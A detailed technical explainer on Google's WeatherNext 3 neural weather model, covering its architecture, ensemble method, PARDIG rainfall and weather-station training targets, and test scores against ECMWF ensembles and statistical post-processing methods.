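The shared features then pass through 32 transformer layers. In each layer, every node combines information from other nodes, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. PARDIG has a smaller network of the same design, and each of its layers covers about 3,500 km in every direction, according to Shalev and colleagues. Over several layers, cloud patterns above the Atlantic can therefore influence the forecast for central Europe. WeatherNext 2 had 24 layers and 768 features per node.

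Separate decoders bring the results back to the two grids. In PARDIG, each grid point receives information from the three mesh nodes at the corners of the triangle around it. The nodes are 110 km apart, with about 158 fine grid points for every node, so the mesh alone could not preserve the detail of the images. The decoder therefore also uses the features that the encoder kept for each grid point. Local detail can thus bypass the mesh, which carries large-scale motion. Output heads, which are small networks for different kinds of data, then turn the features into forecasts of temperature, rain and other variables.

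### How one input gives 64 forecasts

WeatherNext 3 makes 64 forecasts from the same input data. Each forecast uses its own random numbers at each step to change how the network rescales its features. These numbers are the same across the whole globe, so they can shift a whole weather system, such as by moving a storm faster in one forecast than in another, instead of changing every grid point independently.

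These random numbers represent the uncertainty of the weather. To account for possible errors in the network itself, Google trained two copies of it separately and uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. During training, the forecasts being compared with each other have the same parts switched off. In live use, each member has different parts switched off at every step, which makes the members differ more.

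The extra spread is necessary because a network predicts the weather of its training years better than new weather. It learns how much its forecasts should differ from one another based on its errors in training, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. WeatherNext 2 used four separately trained copies of its network. WeatherNext 3 uses only two copies of a larger network, and its developers found dropout important for keeping enough spread.

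### Sixty steps of six hours

Every step of a forecast uses the data from the two preceding six-hour windows. If W₀ stands for all the data in the latest window and W₋₁ for those in the window before it, the paper's formula for a 15-day forecast becomes:

p(W₁, …, W₆₀ | W₋₁, W₀) = p(W₁ | W₋₁, W₀) × p(W₂ | W₀, W₁) × … × p(W₆₀ | W₅₈, W₅₉)

The left side is the probability of a whole sequence of weather, from the first future window to the sixtieth, given the input data. The right side splits it into 60 smaller predictions. The formula assumes that anything older than two windows adds no information, which is why the model needs only 12 mosaics. The network draws one possible W₁, then uses it with W₀ to draw W₂, and continues until day 15, without calculating the probabilities themselves. Each ensemble member is one such sequence.

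In the 14 UTC example, W₀ contains the atmospheric state for 08 UTC and the mosaics from 08 to 13 UTC. The first step predicts the state at 14 UTC, along with hourly surface values from 09 UTC onwards. These hours have already passed, and the images show how the clouds moved during most of them. If HRES has a front too far west, the network can use the images to place it further east at 14 UTC. This resembles data assimilation, and Google's guide calls it "live satellite assimilation". But the network makes the correction as part of its forecast, without first calculating a separate, physically consistent analysis.

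The second step needs images for 14 to 19 UTC, which do not exist yet. WeatherNext 3 therefore predicts all 11 channels of future mosaics along with the weather and uses these predictions as input. Without them, the input would contain no images after two steps. The effect of the real images on wind, humidity and temperature would remain, but the network would no longer have detailed information about the clouds. Google does not include the predicted images in its published forecasts.

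For most variables, the network predicts the change since the last input, but it predicts satellite images directly, probably because clouds and sunlight can change so much in six hours that the previous image is a poor starting point. The images have a moderate weight in training. Each of the 11 channels has a weight of 0.05 in the overall error, for a total of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for six-hourly air temperature near the ground and 0.75 for PARDIG rainfall on the same grid.

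### Training with and without images

The ERA5 training data for WeatherNext 3 begin in 1959, 20 years earlier than for WeatherNext 2, and contain about 500,000 hourly states. HRES data replace ERA5 from 2016. WeatherNext 3 also trained on forecasts that start at every hour of the day, which it needs for its hourly runs.

The mosaic covers only the HRES years. For earlier years, Google fills every satellite channel with its average value. The developers rescale each variable to an average of zero before it enters the network, so a missing image becomes a field of zeros. The network learns from these years to forecast without images. In principle, that training could also help if the satellite feed failed, but the paper includes no test of this.

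The network can use its own rainfall predictions as input from the second step onwards, but measured rainfall estimates arrive too late for the first step. Google therefore hides the rainfall input in 90% of training cases so that the network does not come to depend on it.

Training has ten stages, which the table below groups by purpose. In each update, the developers adjust the network after comparing its forecasts with 64 examples.

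| Part of the training | Grid spacing | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis data, satellite images and rainfall, first in 12-hour and then in 6-hour steps | 1° | 500,000 |
| The same data in more detail | 0.25° | 32,000 |
| Tropical cyclone records added | 0.25° | 25,000 |
| Fine grid added, with HRES as the only atmospheric data | 0.25° and 0.1° | 8,000 |
| Forecasts of two to eight steps in a row | 0.25° and 0.1° | 10,000 |
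| Weather station readings, with the rest of the network unchanged | 0.25° and 0.1° | 16,000 |

About 85% of the training updates use the 1° grid, where a global map has a hundredth as many points as at 0.1°, so the network can learn the large-scale behaviour of the atmosphere with much less compute. Only 18,000 updates, or 3%, train the main network with the 0.1° grid. Satellite images are part of the training from the first stage.

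For every training example, the network makes two forecasts with different random numbers, and the developers score them with the fair version of the CRPS. In most stages, each forecast covers a single step. In the stages with several steps, the network takes its own predicted images as input and learns to handle their errors. The longest training forecasts have eight steps, or 48 hours, while a 15-day forecast takes many more.

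Google trained several versions of WeatherNext 3 on data up to different dates. The version tested on 2024 weather uses training data through 2023, including eight years of satellite images. The version in daily use includes data up to 30 June 2026. Even with satellite images as input, WeatherNext 3 has to adapt when the physics model behind its analyses changes. To prepare the daily version for ECMWF's upgrade in May 2026, Google added experimental data that the new physics model had produced since January.

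Each of the two copies took about 6.7 days to train. Together they used 4.8 chip-years on one generation of TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks, and 8.9 chip-years on a newer one. A chip-year is the work of one processor running for a year, so on average more than 350 processors worked on each copy at once. Much of the difficulty comes from the fine grid, which has 6.5 million points with 1,024 features at each. The network has to handle 6.6 billion numbers, so Google divides the calculation among several processors. A single ensemble member takes about 6.3 minutes on four TPUs, and Google would need 256 TPUs to produce all 64 members in the same time.

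## How WeatherNext 3 learns to predict measured rain and temperature

WeatherNext 3 uses satellite images every time it makes a forecast. Rainfall estimates and weather station readings serve instead as training targets, the correct answers that developers check the network's predictions against.

Training on a more accurate target can keep the network from learning a bias in the analysis. If it trains on an accurate rainfall estimate, it can learn to forecast the right amount of rain, even though it still starts from the same analysis. Training uses past weather, so the estimate is still usable if it arrives months late.

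WeatherNext 3 still learns from analysis data. According to Google's user guide, the model produces three rainfall forecasts: one trained on ECMWF data, one on IMERG and one on PARDIG, which Google labels experimental. It also produces two forecasts of temperature and dewpoint near the ground, one trained on analysis data and one on station readings. Each forecast comes from its own output head, so the forecasts can disagree and users have to choose between them. In training, hourly rainfall has a weight of 0.75 for PARDIG, 0.543 for IMERG and 0.05 for the analysis data.

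### IMERG's rainfall estimate from many satellites

NASA makes IMERG from the satellites of the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) mission. Instruments in low orbit measure microwave radiation, which raindrops and ice particles affect directly. Each satellite passes over a given place only occasionally, so NASA's software shifts the observed rain areas between passes, a technique called morphing. It also uses infrared images from geostationary satellites. The result is a precipitation map every 30 minutes on a 0.1° grid.

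Morphing can smooth out detail and make rain appear to change too slowly. Shalev and colleagues compared rain patterns an hour apart over the United States in 2023 and found a correlation of 0.51 in IMERG but only 0.33 in radar data. Part of the difference is because IMERG gives half-hour averages, while the radar data show single moments.

NASA releases an Early version of IMERG after about four hours and a Final version after about three and a half months. For the Final version, NASA adjusts the monthly totals over land to match rain gauges. WeatherNext 3 trains on this version, using data from June 2000 onward. The Final version currently stops in September 2025 because NASA is preparing a new release, so the last nine months of training data for the daily model contain no IMERG rainfall.

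The Climate Data Guide's *IMERG precipitation algorithm and the Global Precipitation Measurement (GPM) Mission* describes IMERG as less accurate than local radars or gauges. In cold seasons it is no better than physics-based models, and sometimes worse, especially over snow and ice and near mountains. A forecast model that learns only from IMERG will tend to reproduce these errors.

### PARDIG's method

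Google developed PARDIG (Precipitation AI Reanalysis: Densely Inferred GPM) to get closer to measured rain. Its target comes from one satellite, the GPM Core Observatory, whose radar sends out pulses and measures the echoes from rain and snow. These echoes give more direct information about precipitation than the appearance of clouds from above. A NASA product called CORRA combines the echoes with readings from a microwave instrument on the same satellite.

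These measurements are accurate but sparse. Each one covers a patch of ground about 5 km across, and the satellite observes a strip 245 km wide along its path. It collects about 250,000 measurements an hour, which together cover about 1% of the Earth's surface. It returns to the same place only once every few days and observes nothing beyond about 67° north or south.

PARDIG fills the gaps by learning how the footprints relate to data available everywhere. To estimate rain around noon, for example, the network receives four hourly HRES states, from 10:00 to 13:00, and eight satellite mosaics, from 10:00 to 13:30. It can use images from after noon because it estimates past rain instead of forecasting. The network has half as many layers and half as many features per node as WeatherNext 3.

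During training, the network predicts rain at the exact position and time of every footprint between 11:00 and 13:00. Google compares these predictions with the radar measurements and adjusts the network, making 20,000 updates with 32 examples each. Google doesn't score the network's predictions elsewhere. After training, Google has the network predict rain at every point of a global 0.1° grid, every 15 minutes, and averages four of these maps to get hourly rainfall.

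Google's *Oya*, an earlier rainfall dataset, uses only geostationary images as input. Shalev and colleagues point out that Oya also learned from GPM data, but it processes the images in separate patches and has no information about the wind, temperature and humidity below the cloud tops. PARDIG gets this information from the HRES states and processes the whole globe at once.

For each point, the network gives probabilities for 14 ranges of rain rate, from less than 0.01 mm/h to more than 75 mm/h. This avoids the blurring of single forecasts, which have too much light rain and too little heavy rain. Google then converts the probabilities to a rate using a set of thresholds similar to those that Andrychowicz and colleagues used in 2023.

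Suppose the network gives a 40% chance of at least 4 mm/h, a 24% chance of at least 7 mm/h and an 8% chance of at least 15 mm/h. The thresholds for these rates are 34%, 30% and 22%. The chance of at least 4 mm/h is 6 percentage points above its threshold and the chance of at least 7 mm/h is 6 points below, so the estimate is halfway between the two rates, at 5.5 mm/h. With a threshold of 50% for every rate, the estimate would have been below 4 mm/h. Google chose lower thresholds so that heavy rain appears in PARDIG about as often as in the radar data.

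The team left IMERG out of PARDIG's inputs because the network relied on it too much in early experiments. IMERG is most accurate where the Core Observatory has just passed, and PARDIG trains only there. With IMERG as an input, the network's estimates agreed better with the satellite radar but worse with independent measurements. The team also excluded ground radars and rain gauges, which left both available for testing.

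WeatherNext 3 was trained on an earlier internal version of PARDIG that includes microwave measurements and starts in 1999. The near-real-time version that Google later released starts in 2016. Shalev and colleagues describe the two as closely similar, but their published tests apply to the released version.

### PARDIG's accuracy against ground radar and gauges

Shalev and colleagues compared PARDIG with radar networks in the United States, Europe and Japan for 2016 to 2023, and with 36,678 rain gauges worldwide for 2018 to 2023. They mainly used the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Suppose radar shows at least 1 mm of rain in 100 grid cells, and an estimate also has 100 such cells, 65 of them in the right place. The estimate has 65 hits, 35 misses and 35 false alarms, so its index is 65 / 135 = 0.48. A perfect estimate scores 1. The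 index leaves out correctly dry cells, which would otherwise dominate the score because most of the world is dry at any given time.

The comparison included ERA5, the first six hours of each HRES forecast, IMERG and the dataset from *MSWEP V3* (2026), which uses machine learning to merge satellite and reanalysis products. The MSWEP version tested also contains corrections from rain gauges.

| Critical success index for hourly rain | ERA5 | HRES | IMERG Final | MSWEP | PARDIG |
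|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radar, at least 1 mm | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| US radar, at least 4 mm | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| European radar, at least 1 mm | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| European radar, at least 4 mm | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Japanese radar, at least 1 mm | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Japanese radar, at least 4 mm | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
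| Gauges worldwide, at least 1 mm | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gauges worldwide, at least 4 mm | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

PARDIG scores highest in every row, and its advantage over the physics-based data grows with the rain rate. When US radar showed at least 4 mm in an hour, PARDIG also showed that much in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for ERA5. ERA5 also has too much drizzle, with at least 0.1 mm/h over 18% of the globe at a typical moment, compared with 10% for IMERG and 7% for PARDIG. PARDIG's figure may be too low, because the satellite radar misses some of the lightest rain.

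Small errors in storm position do not explain the gap in heavy-rain scores between PARDIG and the other two estimates, MSWEP and IMERG. Putting storms a few kilometres away from their true position can lower an estimate's score, so the team also compared the share of wet cells within areas about 100 km wide, where such errors matter less. For at least 25 mm in an hour over the United States, PARDIG scored 0.51 on this measure, MSWEP 0.26 and IMERG 0.13.

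PARDIG beat IMERG at 89.9% of the gauges, lost at 4.6%, and nearly tied at the rest. In the tropics and subtropics, it beat IMERG at 96.8% of gauges, which matters for a global forecast model because ERA5's rainfall is least reliable in the tropics. MSWEP was a harder test because it uses readings from many of the same gauges, but PARDIG still beat it at 65.4% of the gauges.

Most of the test years overlap with PARDIG's training years, although the network never received ground measurements. The team also tested PARDIG on 2024 and 2025, which were kept out of training. Against US radar, the index for 1 mm of rain was 0.49 and 0.48, about the same as before. Against the satellite radar, it fell from about 0.51 to 0.47. PARDIG had therefore memorised some of its training examples, but this did not inflate its scores against ground radar.

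PARDIG's results are weaker in mountains and in cold weather. Most of the gauges where IMERG did better than PARDIG are at high elevations, for example in the Rockies and the Alps. In the Alps, PARDIG has too little precipitation in winter compared with summer, whereas ERA5, IMERG and MSWEP follow the seasons closely. This may be because the satellite radar detects light snow poorly. Beyond 67° latitude, PARDIG has no radar measurements to learn from, and Shalev and colleagues advise caution with its estimates there. WeatherNext 3 nevertheless learns from PARDIG over the whole globe.

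### Weather stations, ships and buoys

For temperature and dewpoint, WeatherNext 3 learns from the measurements themselves. Google combined three sources:

| Source | Instruments | Amount of data in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| METAR | Airport weather stations worldwide | About 5,000 stations |
| Mesonet | Dense regional station networks, mostly in Europe and North America | About 15,000 stations |
| ICOADS | Ships and buoys | About 3,000 reports an hour |

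The combined dataset starts in 2001, but *WeatherNext 3* lists 2016 as the first year of station data in training, which is also when the fine-grid data begin. Google keeps one report per station per hour and uses the quality flags that come with the METAR and Mesonet data. The ship and buoy data have no such flags, so Google removes temperatures below −20 °C or above 40 °C.

Google also excluded a random 5% of the land stations, about 1,000, from every year of the training data. Testing on these stations shows whether the model has learned general patterns in local temperature or only memorised the quirks of individual stations.

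Stations do not line up with the grids that the rest of the network uses, so the station head predicts the temperature at the exact position and height of each station. If Google had assigned every reading to the nearest grid point, a thermometer in a valley and another on the ridge above it might have shared one point. PARDIG handles its radar footprints in almost the same way, except that its output head receives no information about height or land and sea.

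### From grid features to a mountain valley

The formula for the station head, slightly simplified, is:

v(s, t) = F( I(C(X), s), m(s, t) )

Here v is the predicted temperature and dewpoint at place s and time t. X is the features at every point of the 0.1° grid, both those that the encoder kept and those that come back from the mesh. C is a small network that combines each point's features with those of its neighbours and produces 768 numbers per point. I interpolates these numbers to s. m is another 768 numbers, which a separate small network calculates from the height of the place, whether it is on land or at sea, and the time. F, a third small network, turns the interpolated numbers and m into the forecast.

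Suppose a user wants the temperature at 16 UTC on the floor of an Alpine valley, at 46.57°N, 8.34°E and 1,300 m above sea level. The four surrounding grid points lie at 46.5° and 46.6°N and at 8.3° and 8.4°E. The location is seven tenths of the way north and four tenths of the way east between them, so the northwest point gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The northeast, southwest and southeast points get 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. If one of the 768 features has the values 1.0, 0.5, 2.0 and 1.5 at these points, in the same order, its value at the location is 0.42 × 1.0 + 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 2.0 + 0.12 × 1.5 = 1.10.

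The station head then adds the local information: 1,300 m, land, and the position of 16 UTC within the current six-hour step. Time runs from −1 to 0 within each step, so if the step ends at 18 UTC, the value for 16 UTC is −2/6, or about −0.33. The head uses these numbers to calculate a temperature and a dewpoint for each of the 64 ensemble members separately. Their features differ, so the user gets 64 possible temperatures for the valley.

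Forecasters usually correct a grid value for height with a fixed rule, such as 6.5 °C per kilometre. If the ground at the surrounding grid points averages 2,000 m, this rule raises the forecast temperature for the valley by about 4.6 °C. On calm, clear winter nights, however, cold air often collects in valleys and can make the valley floor colder than the slopes, in which case the rule adjusts the forecast in the wrong direction. The station head receives information about wind, cloud and the surrounding terrain, so it can in principle learn from other valleys when to raise the temperature and when to lower it. The paper does not test such nights separately.

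For its published forecasts, Google queries the station head every hour on a 0.05° grid of about 26 million points. The height at each point is an average over a cell about 5 km across, which again smooths out some of the valley. If the valley is at 1,300 m but its cell averages 1,500 m, the error would be about 1.3 °C under the fixed rule. Google also tried querying the exact positions of the test stations, but this barely changed its scores. Most stations are probably not in such steep terrain.

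### Balancing a few stations against millions of grid points

One hour of PARDIG rainfall data on the 0.1° grid contains about 6.5 million values. The three station sources together provide at most about 23,000 temperatures per hour. If every value counted equally in training, rainfall would outweigh station temperature by about 280 to 1, and better station predictions would lower the training loss only slightly.

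Google therefore averages the errors within each kind of data before adding them up:

total error = sum over all kinds of data of (weight × average error)

With this formula, each dataset's total influence depends only on its weight, however many measurements it contains. Station temperature has a weight of 1.0 and PARDIG rainfall 0.75. Because there are far fewer station readings, each one counts about 380 times as much as a single PARDIG value. But within the station data, every report counts equally, and most reports come from the dense networks of Europe and North America.

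The averaging matters less for stations than it appears from the formula, because Google trains the station head separately. During the 16,000 updates with station readings, Google keeps the values in the shared network and all other output heads fixed, so the rainfall errors have no effect on training.

The paper does not explain why Google froze the shared network, but freezing has two fairly clear benefits. It takes less computing, and it avoids the risk that training on stations mostly in Europe and North America could make forecasts worse over the oceans or higher in the atmosphere. The drawback is that station readings can improve how WeatherNext 3 translates its features into local temperature, but not the features themselves. If the model moves a cold front too quickly, the station head receives features with the front in the wrong place. The rainfall targets, by contrast, help train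 the shared network from the first stage.

Google trains the station head in two stages. The first 12,000 updates come before the last adjustment of the shared network, which trains it on eight-step forecasts. That adjustment slightly changes the network's features, so the station head then gets another 4,000 updates to adapt to them.

Scoring each place and hour separately allows the network to get a good score from an ensemble in which one member is slightly too warm worldwide and another slightly too cold. Because each six-hour step uses new random numbers, a member's temperature can also jump from one step to the next. For rainfall and cloud, Google reduced the worldwide bias by scoring the global average as well. It tried the same for stations but left it out because it strengthened artificial patterns in the shape of the mesh. Medians and other percentiles of the station forecasts show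 almost no jumps between steps outside Antarctica, which makes them more reliable than a single member.

### Analysis data within the observation targets

Analysis data influence even the targets that come from observations. PARDIG receives HRES or ERA5 fields as input, and where the satellite images are ambiguous, its rainfall may follow the analysis. The daily cycle of tropical rain hints at this. In parts of South America, Central Africa and South Asia, rain peaks earliest in ERA5, about an hour later in PARDIG, and another one to two hours later in IMERG. These regions have no dense radar network to show which timing is correct, but physics models are known to start afternoon showers too early over land.

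ERA5 influences the station data through a filter that Google uses to remove every training report that differs from ERA5 by more than 5 °C. The filter removes reports from broken thermometers and ships with wrong recorded positions, but also correct readings from places where ERA5 is badly wrong. If a valley cools to −18 °C on a clear night and ERA5 has −11 °C, the network never trains on that reading. The user guide omits this step when it describes the training data as "raw weather station observations".

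The filter probably removes few reports overall. Li and colleagues found a typical difference of 2.14 °C between ERA5 and stations, and if the differences followed a bell curve, about 2% would exceed 5 °C. The share must be higher in mountains. Height alone makes the valley in the example about 4.6 °C warmer than its surroundings, so another half a degree of difference would exclude it, unless Google first corrects for height, which the paper does not mention. The filter applies only to training. In tests, Google removes only readings flagged as bad by quality checks, so the test scores include cases in which ERA5 was far off.

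Analysis data has a third use, which is to make up for missing stations. In early versions, the station head had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some oceans at high latitudes, where it had few or no measurements to learn from. Google therefore added 2,000 "pseudo-stations" at random places every hour, with temperatures and dewpoints interpolated from ERA5 or HRES. The head then learns to stay close to the analysis in regions without real stations.

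According to the paper, the pseudo-stations greatly reduced the biases and did not make the forecasts worse at held-out stations. However, the held-out stations come from the same networks as the training stations, so they are rare in the regions the pseudo-stations are meant to help. The test is evidence that the method does no harm in Europe or North America, but it doesn't measure forecast accuracy in the high Andes. If the analysis has a bias there, the station head will probably learn it. The paper describes the station head as badly constrained in Antarctica even with the pseudo-stations.

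### Tropical cyclone records

WeatherNext 3 also learns from IBTrACS, an international archive of past tropical cyclones. For each storm, the archive gives the position, lowest pressure, highest sustained wind and size of the area with strong winds. Meteorological agencies estimate these values from all the evidence available after the storm, so unlike station temperatures, they are not direct measurements.

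Cyclone records help because a coarse grid averages out the strongest winds, which often blow in a narrow ring around the eye. Training the network to predict these records lets it give the highest wind speed as a separate number, even if no grid point in its wind forecast is that high.

Google interpolates the cyclone records, which start in 1979, to every hour to match the hourly forecast starts, and converts them into maps on the 0.25° grid. One map shows whether a cyclone is present, and others give its pressure, wind and size. The maps for presence, pressure and highest wind each have a weight of 20, more than any other target. Google first trains the new output heads for 5,000 updates with the shared network frozen, then trains everything together for another 20,000. This second stage allows the cyclone records to change the shared features, which the station readings can't do.

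The method comes from WeatherNext Cyclones, an earlier model whose grid cells are 28 km wide. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the model's accuracy in predicting a cyclone's strength on such a coarse grid surprised scientists, because forecasters had long considered very fine grids the main requirement for doing so. Researchers still don't know why it works so well.

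## Tests on the weather of 2024

Google's main test of WeatherNext 3 covers all of 2024. The model had lower errors than older global models for nearly every variable, but how much lower depends heavily on the data that Google checked the forecasts against. For rain, the improvement ranges from about 10% to 60%.

### The models and the reference data

Google tested a version of WeatherNext 3 trained on data up to the end of 2023. During development, the team checked its design choices with a version trained only to the end of 2022, which left 2024 for the final test.

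The main baseline is WeatherNext 2, also trained on data through 2023. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, is the second baseline and the only one for variables that WeatherNext 2 does not predict, such as cloud cover and sunshine. Most scores come from forecasts that start at 00 and 12 UTC. Lead times are nominal (counted from the time of the input analysis), except in a separate test of hourly updates.

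No single dataset gives the true weather everywhere, so *WeatherNext 3* uses several:

| Reference data | Coverage | Use in training WeatherNext 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0 analyses | Whole globe | Input and target |
| Held-out METAR stations | About 250 airports | None |
| IMERG Final rainfall | Global | Target for one output head |
| MRMS radar rainfall | Contiguous United States | None |
| Rain gauges | Many countries, unevenly | None |
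| IBTrACS cyclone records | All ocean basins with cyclones | Target, for earlier years |

When a forecast has a coarser grid than the reference data, Google interpolates the forecast to the finer grid or to the position of the station. This puts coarse forecasts at a disadvantage, but anyone who uses them to find the weather at one place has the same problem.

One detail of the scoring made ENS look worse, and another made it look better. Some of the ENS forecasts came from an archive that stores them at reduced resolution, which the developers estimate raised the CRPS of ENS by about 0.02 °C for temperature and 0.02 m/s for wind. Google also had only 48 of the 51 ENS members, so it scored ENS with the fair CRPS, which does not penalize small ensembles. Both effects are much smaller than most of the differences between ENS and WeatherNext 3.

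### Scores against analyses

For wind, temperature, humidity and pressure patterns above the surface, WeatherNext 3's CRPS was roughly 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's. The paper equates this with about six hours of lead time, so a forecast for five and a half days ahead would be about as good as the older model's forecast for five and a quarter. The conversion depends on how fast errors grow. If the CRPS rises by 5% every six hours, or about 22% a day, a model with a 5% lower score reaches any given error six hours later.

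Weather forecasts have traditionally gained about one day of lead time per decade. At that rate, a six-hour gain would take two and a half years, but WeatherNext 3 came out just over a year after Google published the method behind WeatherNext 2.

The largest gains were in humidity at middle and upper levels. The developers read this as a hint that the satellite images helped, which is plausible because two of the image channels respond to water vapour. But WeatherNext 3 also has a larger network and more training data than its predecessor, so this comparison cannot show how much the images contributed.

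WeatherNext 3 also did better than WeatherNext 2 on every surface variable that both models predict, most of all on temperature. Part of this advantage comes from its finer grid. Google scored the surface forecasts on a 0.1° grid, which required interpolating WeatherNext 2's 0.25° forecasts. The two grids share a point every 0.5°, where no interpolation is needed, and WeatherNext 3 was still ahead at these points, but by a smaller margin. Interpolation worsened WeatherNext 2's scores most in early forecasts of temperature and sea-level pressure.

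The improvements over ENS were even larger, and they extended to dewpoint, cloud cover and solar radiation. WeatherNext 3 also learned to predict the direct sunlight that would reach the ground under a clear sky, but these forecasts were much worse than expected. Google does not publish them or include their scores in the paper.

WeatherNext 3 did worse than its predecessor on some variables at a lead time of 6 hours and occasionally at 12 hours. The developers don't know why. They point out that global forecasts take about seven hours to reach users, so nobody uses a 6-hour forecast. That argument doesn't apply to the 12-hour forecasts, which arrive about five hours before the time they predict.

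The choice of reference data also limits what these scores show. Both WeatherNext models were trained to predict HRES analyses, so a model that reproduces a bias in those analyses scores better than one that predicts the true temperature. The largest reported surface gain is in temperature, which is also the variable for which HRES-fc0 differs most from HRES-an, ECMWF's usual reference. Scoring forecasts against station readings avoids both rewarding such biases and having to choose between analyses.

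### Scores at weather stations

At short lead times, the WeatherNext 3 station head's CRPS for temperature at the held-out METAR stations was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. The gain over ENS was similar for relative humidity, which Google calculates from temperature and dewpoint. WeatherNext 2 does not forecast dewpoint, so it is not included in the humidity comparison.

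WeatherNext 3 also predicts temperature on the 0.1° grid with a head trained on analyses. This head and the station head share a network, satellite images and a starting analysis, so comparing them shows the value of the station head's own design and training. The head trained on analyses did well against the older models, but the station head had a substantially lower error.

The difference is especially large in the first few hours, when the analysis output scores poorly. The developers think this is because the starting analysis does not match the station readings. The ensemble members are also still close together. If they all predict about 10 °C and the thermometer shows 12 °C, the CRPS is close to the full 2 °C error. As the members spread out, more of them come near the reading, and the score improves sharply even though the forecast is for a later time. The station head was trained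 on station readings, so it could learn to correct typical errors and to give its ensemble enough spread to account for the remaining errors.

For wind speed, WeatherNext 3 had about 5% lower CRPS at early lead times. It never trained on measured wind, so its wind forecast comes from the analysis output. Wind readings are also noisy, so much of the error is present from the first hours and no forecast can remove it. This makes a given improvement look smaller in percentage terms.

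Google also checked whether the station head had memorised its training stations. Comparing its errors at those stations with its errors at other stations could mislead, because the weather may be easier to predict in one group. WeatherNext 2 and ENS serve as controls because neither learned from individual stations. Both had slightly higher errors at the training stations, so those stations were a little harder to predict. The station head, however, had almost the same temperature error in both groups and a slightly lower humidity error at the training stations. It had therefore adapted to its training stations, but Google estimated the effect at only a few percent.

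This is good evidence that the station head works at new sites in regions with many stations. The evidence is weaker for regions with few, because many held-out stations have training stations nearby. Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vernier*, measured the effect of nearby training stations on a different model. Vernier is a neural network that uses station readings to refine forecasts from HRRR, a US physics-based model with a 3 km grid. When the researchers held out scattered 50 km by 50 km squares, Vernier's temperature error was about 26% lower than HRRR's. When they held out larger regions, it was about 22% lower in the cold deserts of the western United States and only 12% to 13% lower in the Great Plains. Google has not published a similar test for WeatherNext 3.

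### Comparison with statistical correction

Weather services have corrected model forecasts with station records since the 1970s. In its test, Google applied almost no such correction to WeatherNext 2 and ENS. It adjusted their temperature forecasts for the difference in height between the model grid and the station, which helped the coarser forecasts most, but it did not correct them for other local errors, such as when a valley is always colder at night than the model predicts. The station head did not need the height adjustment.

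The classic method, model output statistics (MOS), fits a straight line to past forecasts and readings at a station:

corrected forecast = a + b × original forecast

Suppose readings at a station averaged −3 °C when the model predicted 0 °C, 8 °C when it predicted 10 °C, and 19 °C when it predicted 20 °C. The best-fitting line has a = −3 and b = 1.1, so a new forecast of 5 °C becomes 2.5 °C. Ensemble MOS, or EMOS, also corrects the uncertainty. In its simplest form, it replaces the single value with a bell curve whose width matches the errors that remain after the correction.

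Even a simple correction can produce gains of the size that Google reports. *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (2015) applied EMOS to ECMWF's ensemble. With one set of values for a and b at all stations, the CRPS for temperature fell by 28%, from 2.50 to 1.79. The average absolute error fell by only 11%, from 2.81 to 2.49, so much of the gain came from correcting the ensemble's spread, which had been far too small. Fitting each station separately improved the CRPS considerably further.

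These corrections, like the station head, help most at short lead times. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) tested EMOS on more than ten years of temperature forecasts, with lead times of up to ten days. EMOS substantially lowered the CRPS at the vast majority of stations for every lead time, but the gain shrank as lead time grew. At long lead times, most of the error comes from the large-scale weather pattern, which a local correction cannot fix.

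If EMOS lowered the CRPS of today's ENS by the same 28%, an ENS score of 100 would fall to 72. The station head, 40% below the original ENS, would score 60, which is 17% below the corrected version. This is a rough estimate. The station head's lead could be larger, because ENS has improved since that study, which leaves less to correct, and the height adjustment already provides part of the gain. It could also be smaller, because fitting each station separately would help ENS more.

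More advanced corrections use neural networks. In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (2018), they beat EMOS, fitted separately to each station, at most stations. Locally fitted methods did better at a few sites with unusual errors, and often on coasts and offshore. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) still used a network of this type as its benchmark. Such a network learns from all stations together and minimises the CRPS, as the station head of WeatherNext 3 does, so it would have been a natural baseline for Google's test.

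In the nearest available comparison, Shah and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with corrected HRRR forecasts at stations in and around the United States from January to September 2026, for lead times of 3 to 48 hours. For EMOS, they fitted a separate line for each station and each six-hour part of the day, using records from 2017 to 2025.

| CRPS at stations | Temperature | Dewpoint | Wind speed |
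|---|---|---|---|
| HRRR, uncorrected | 1.67 °C | 2.57 °C | 1.91 m/s |
| HRRR corrected with EMOS | 1.03 °C | 1.47 °C | 0.51 m/s |
| HRRR refined with Vernier | 0.83 °C | 1.08 °C | 0.46 m/s |
| WeatherNext 3 | 0.89 °C | 1.03 °C | 1.10 m/s |

WeatherNext 3 beat EMOS by 14% for temperature and 30% for dewpoint, the two variables it learned from stations. For wind, its error was more than twice that of EMOS. Most of the wind readings came from volunteers' stations and regional networks, where many instruments stand low or in sheltered places and measure less wind than a standard airport mast. Fitting a line to each station's data easily corrects for this difference. Google's 5% lead over uncorrected wind forecasts at airports is therefore weak evidence that WeatherNext 3 would beat corrected ones.

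This comparison does not settle the question for temperature either, because HRRR gives a single forecast while WeatherNext 3 averages 64, and an average usually has a smaller error. A decisive test would apply EMOS or a neural network to WeatherNext 2 or ENS and score the result at the same held-out stations. Vernier's result shows that a separate correction step can have a lower temperature error than a station head inside a global model, at least where it can start from a detailed regional forecast.

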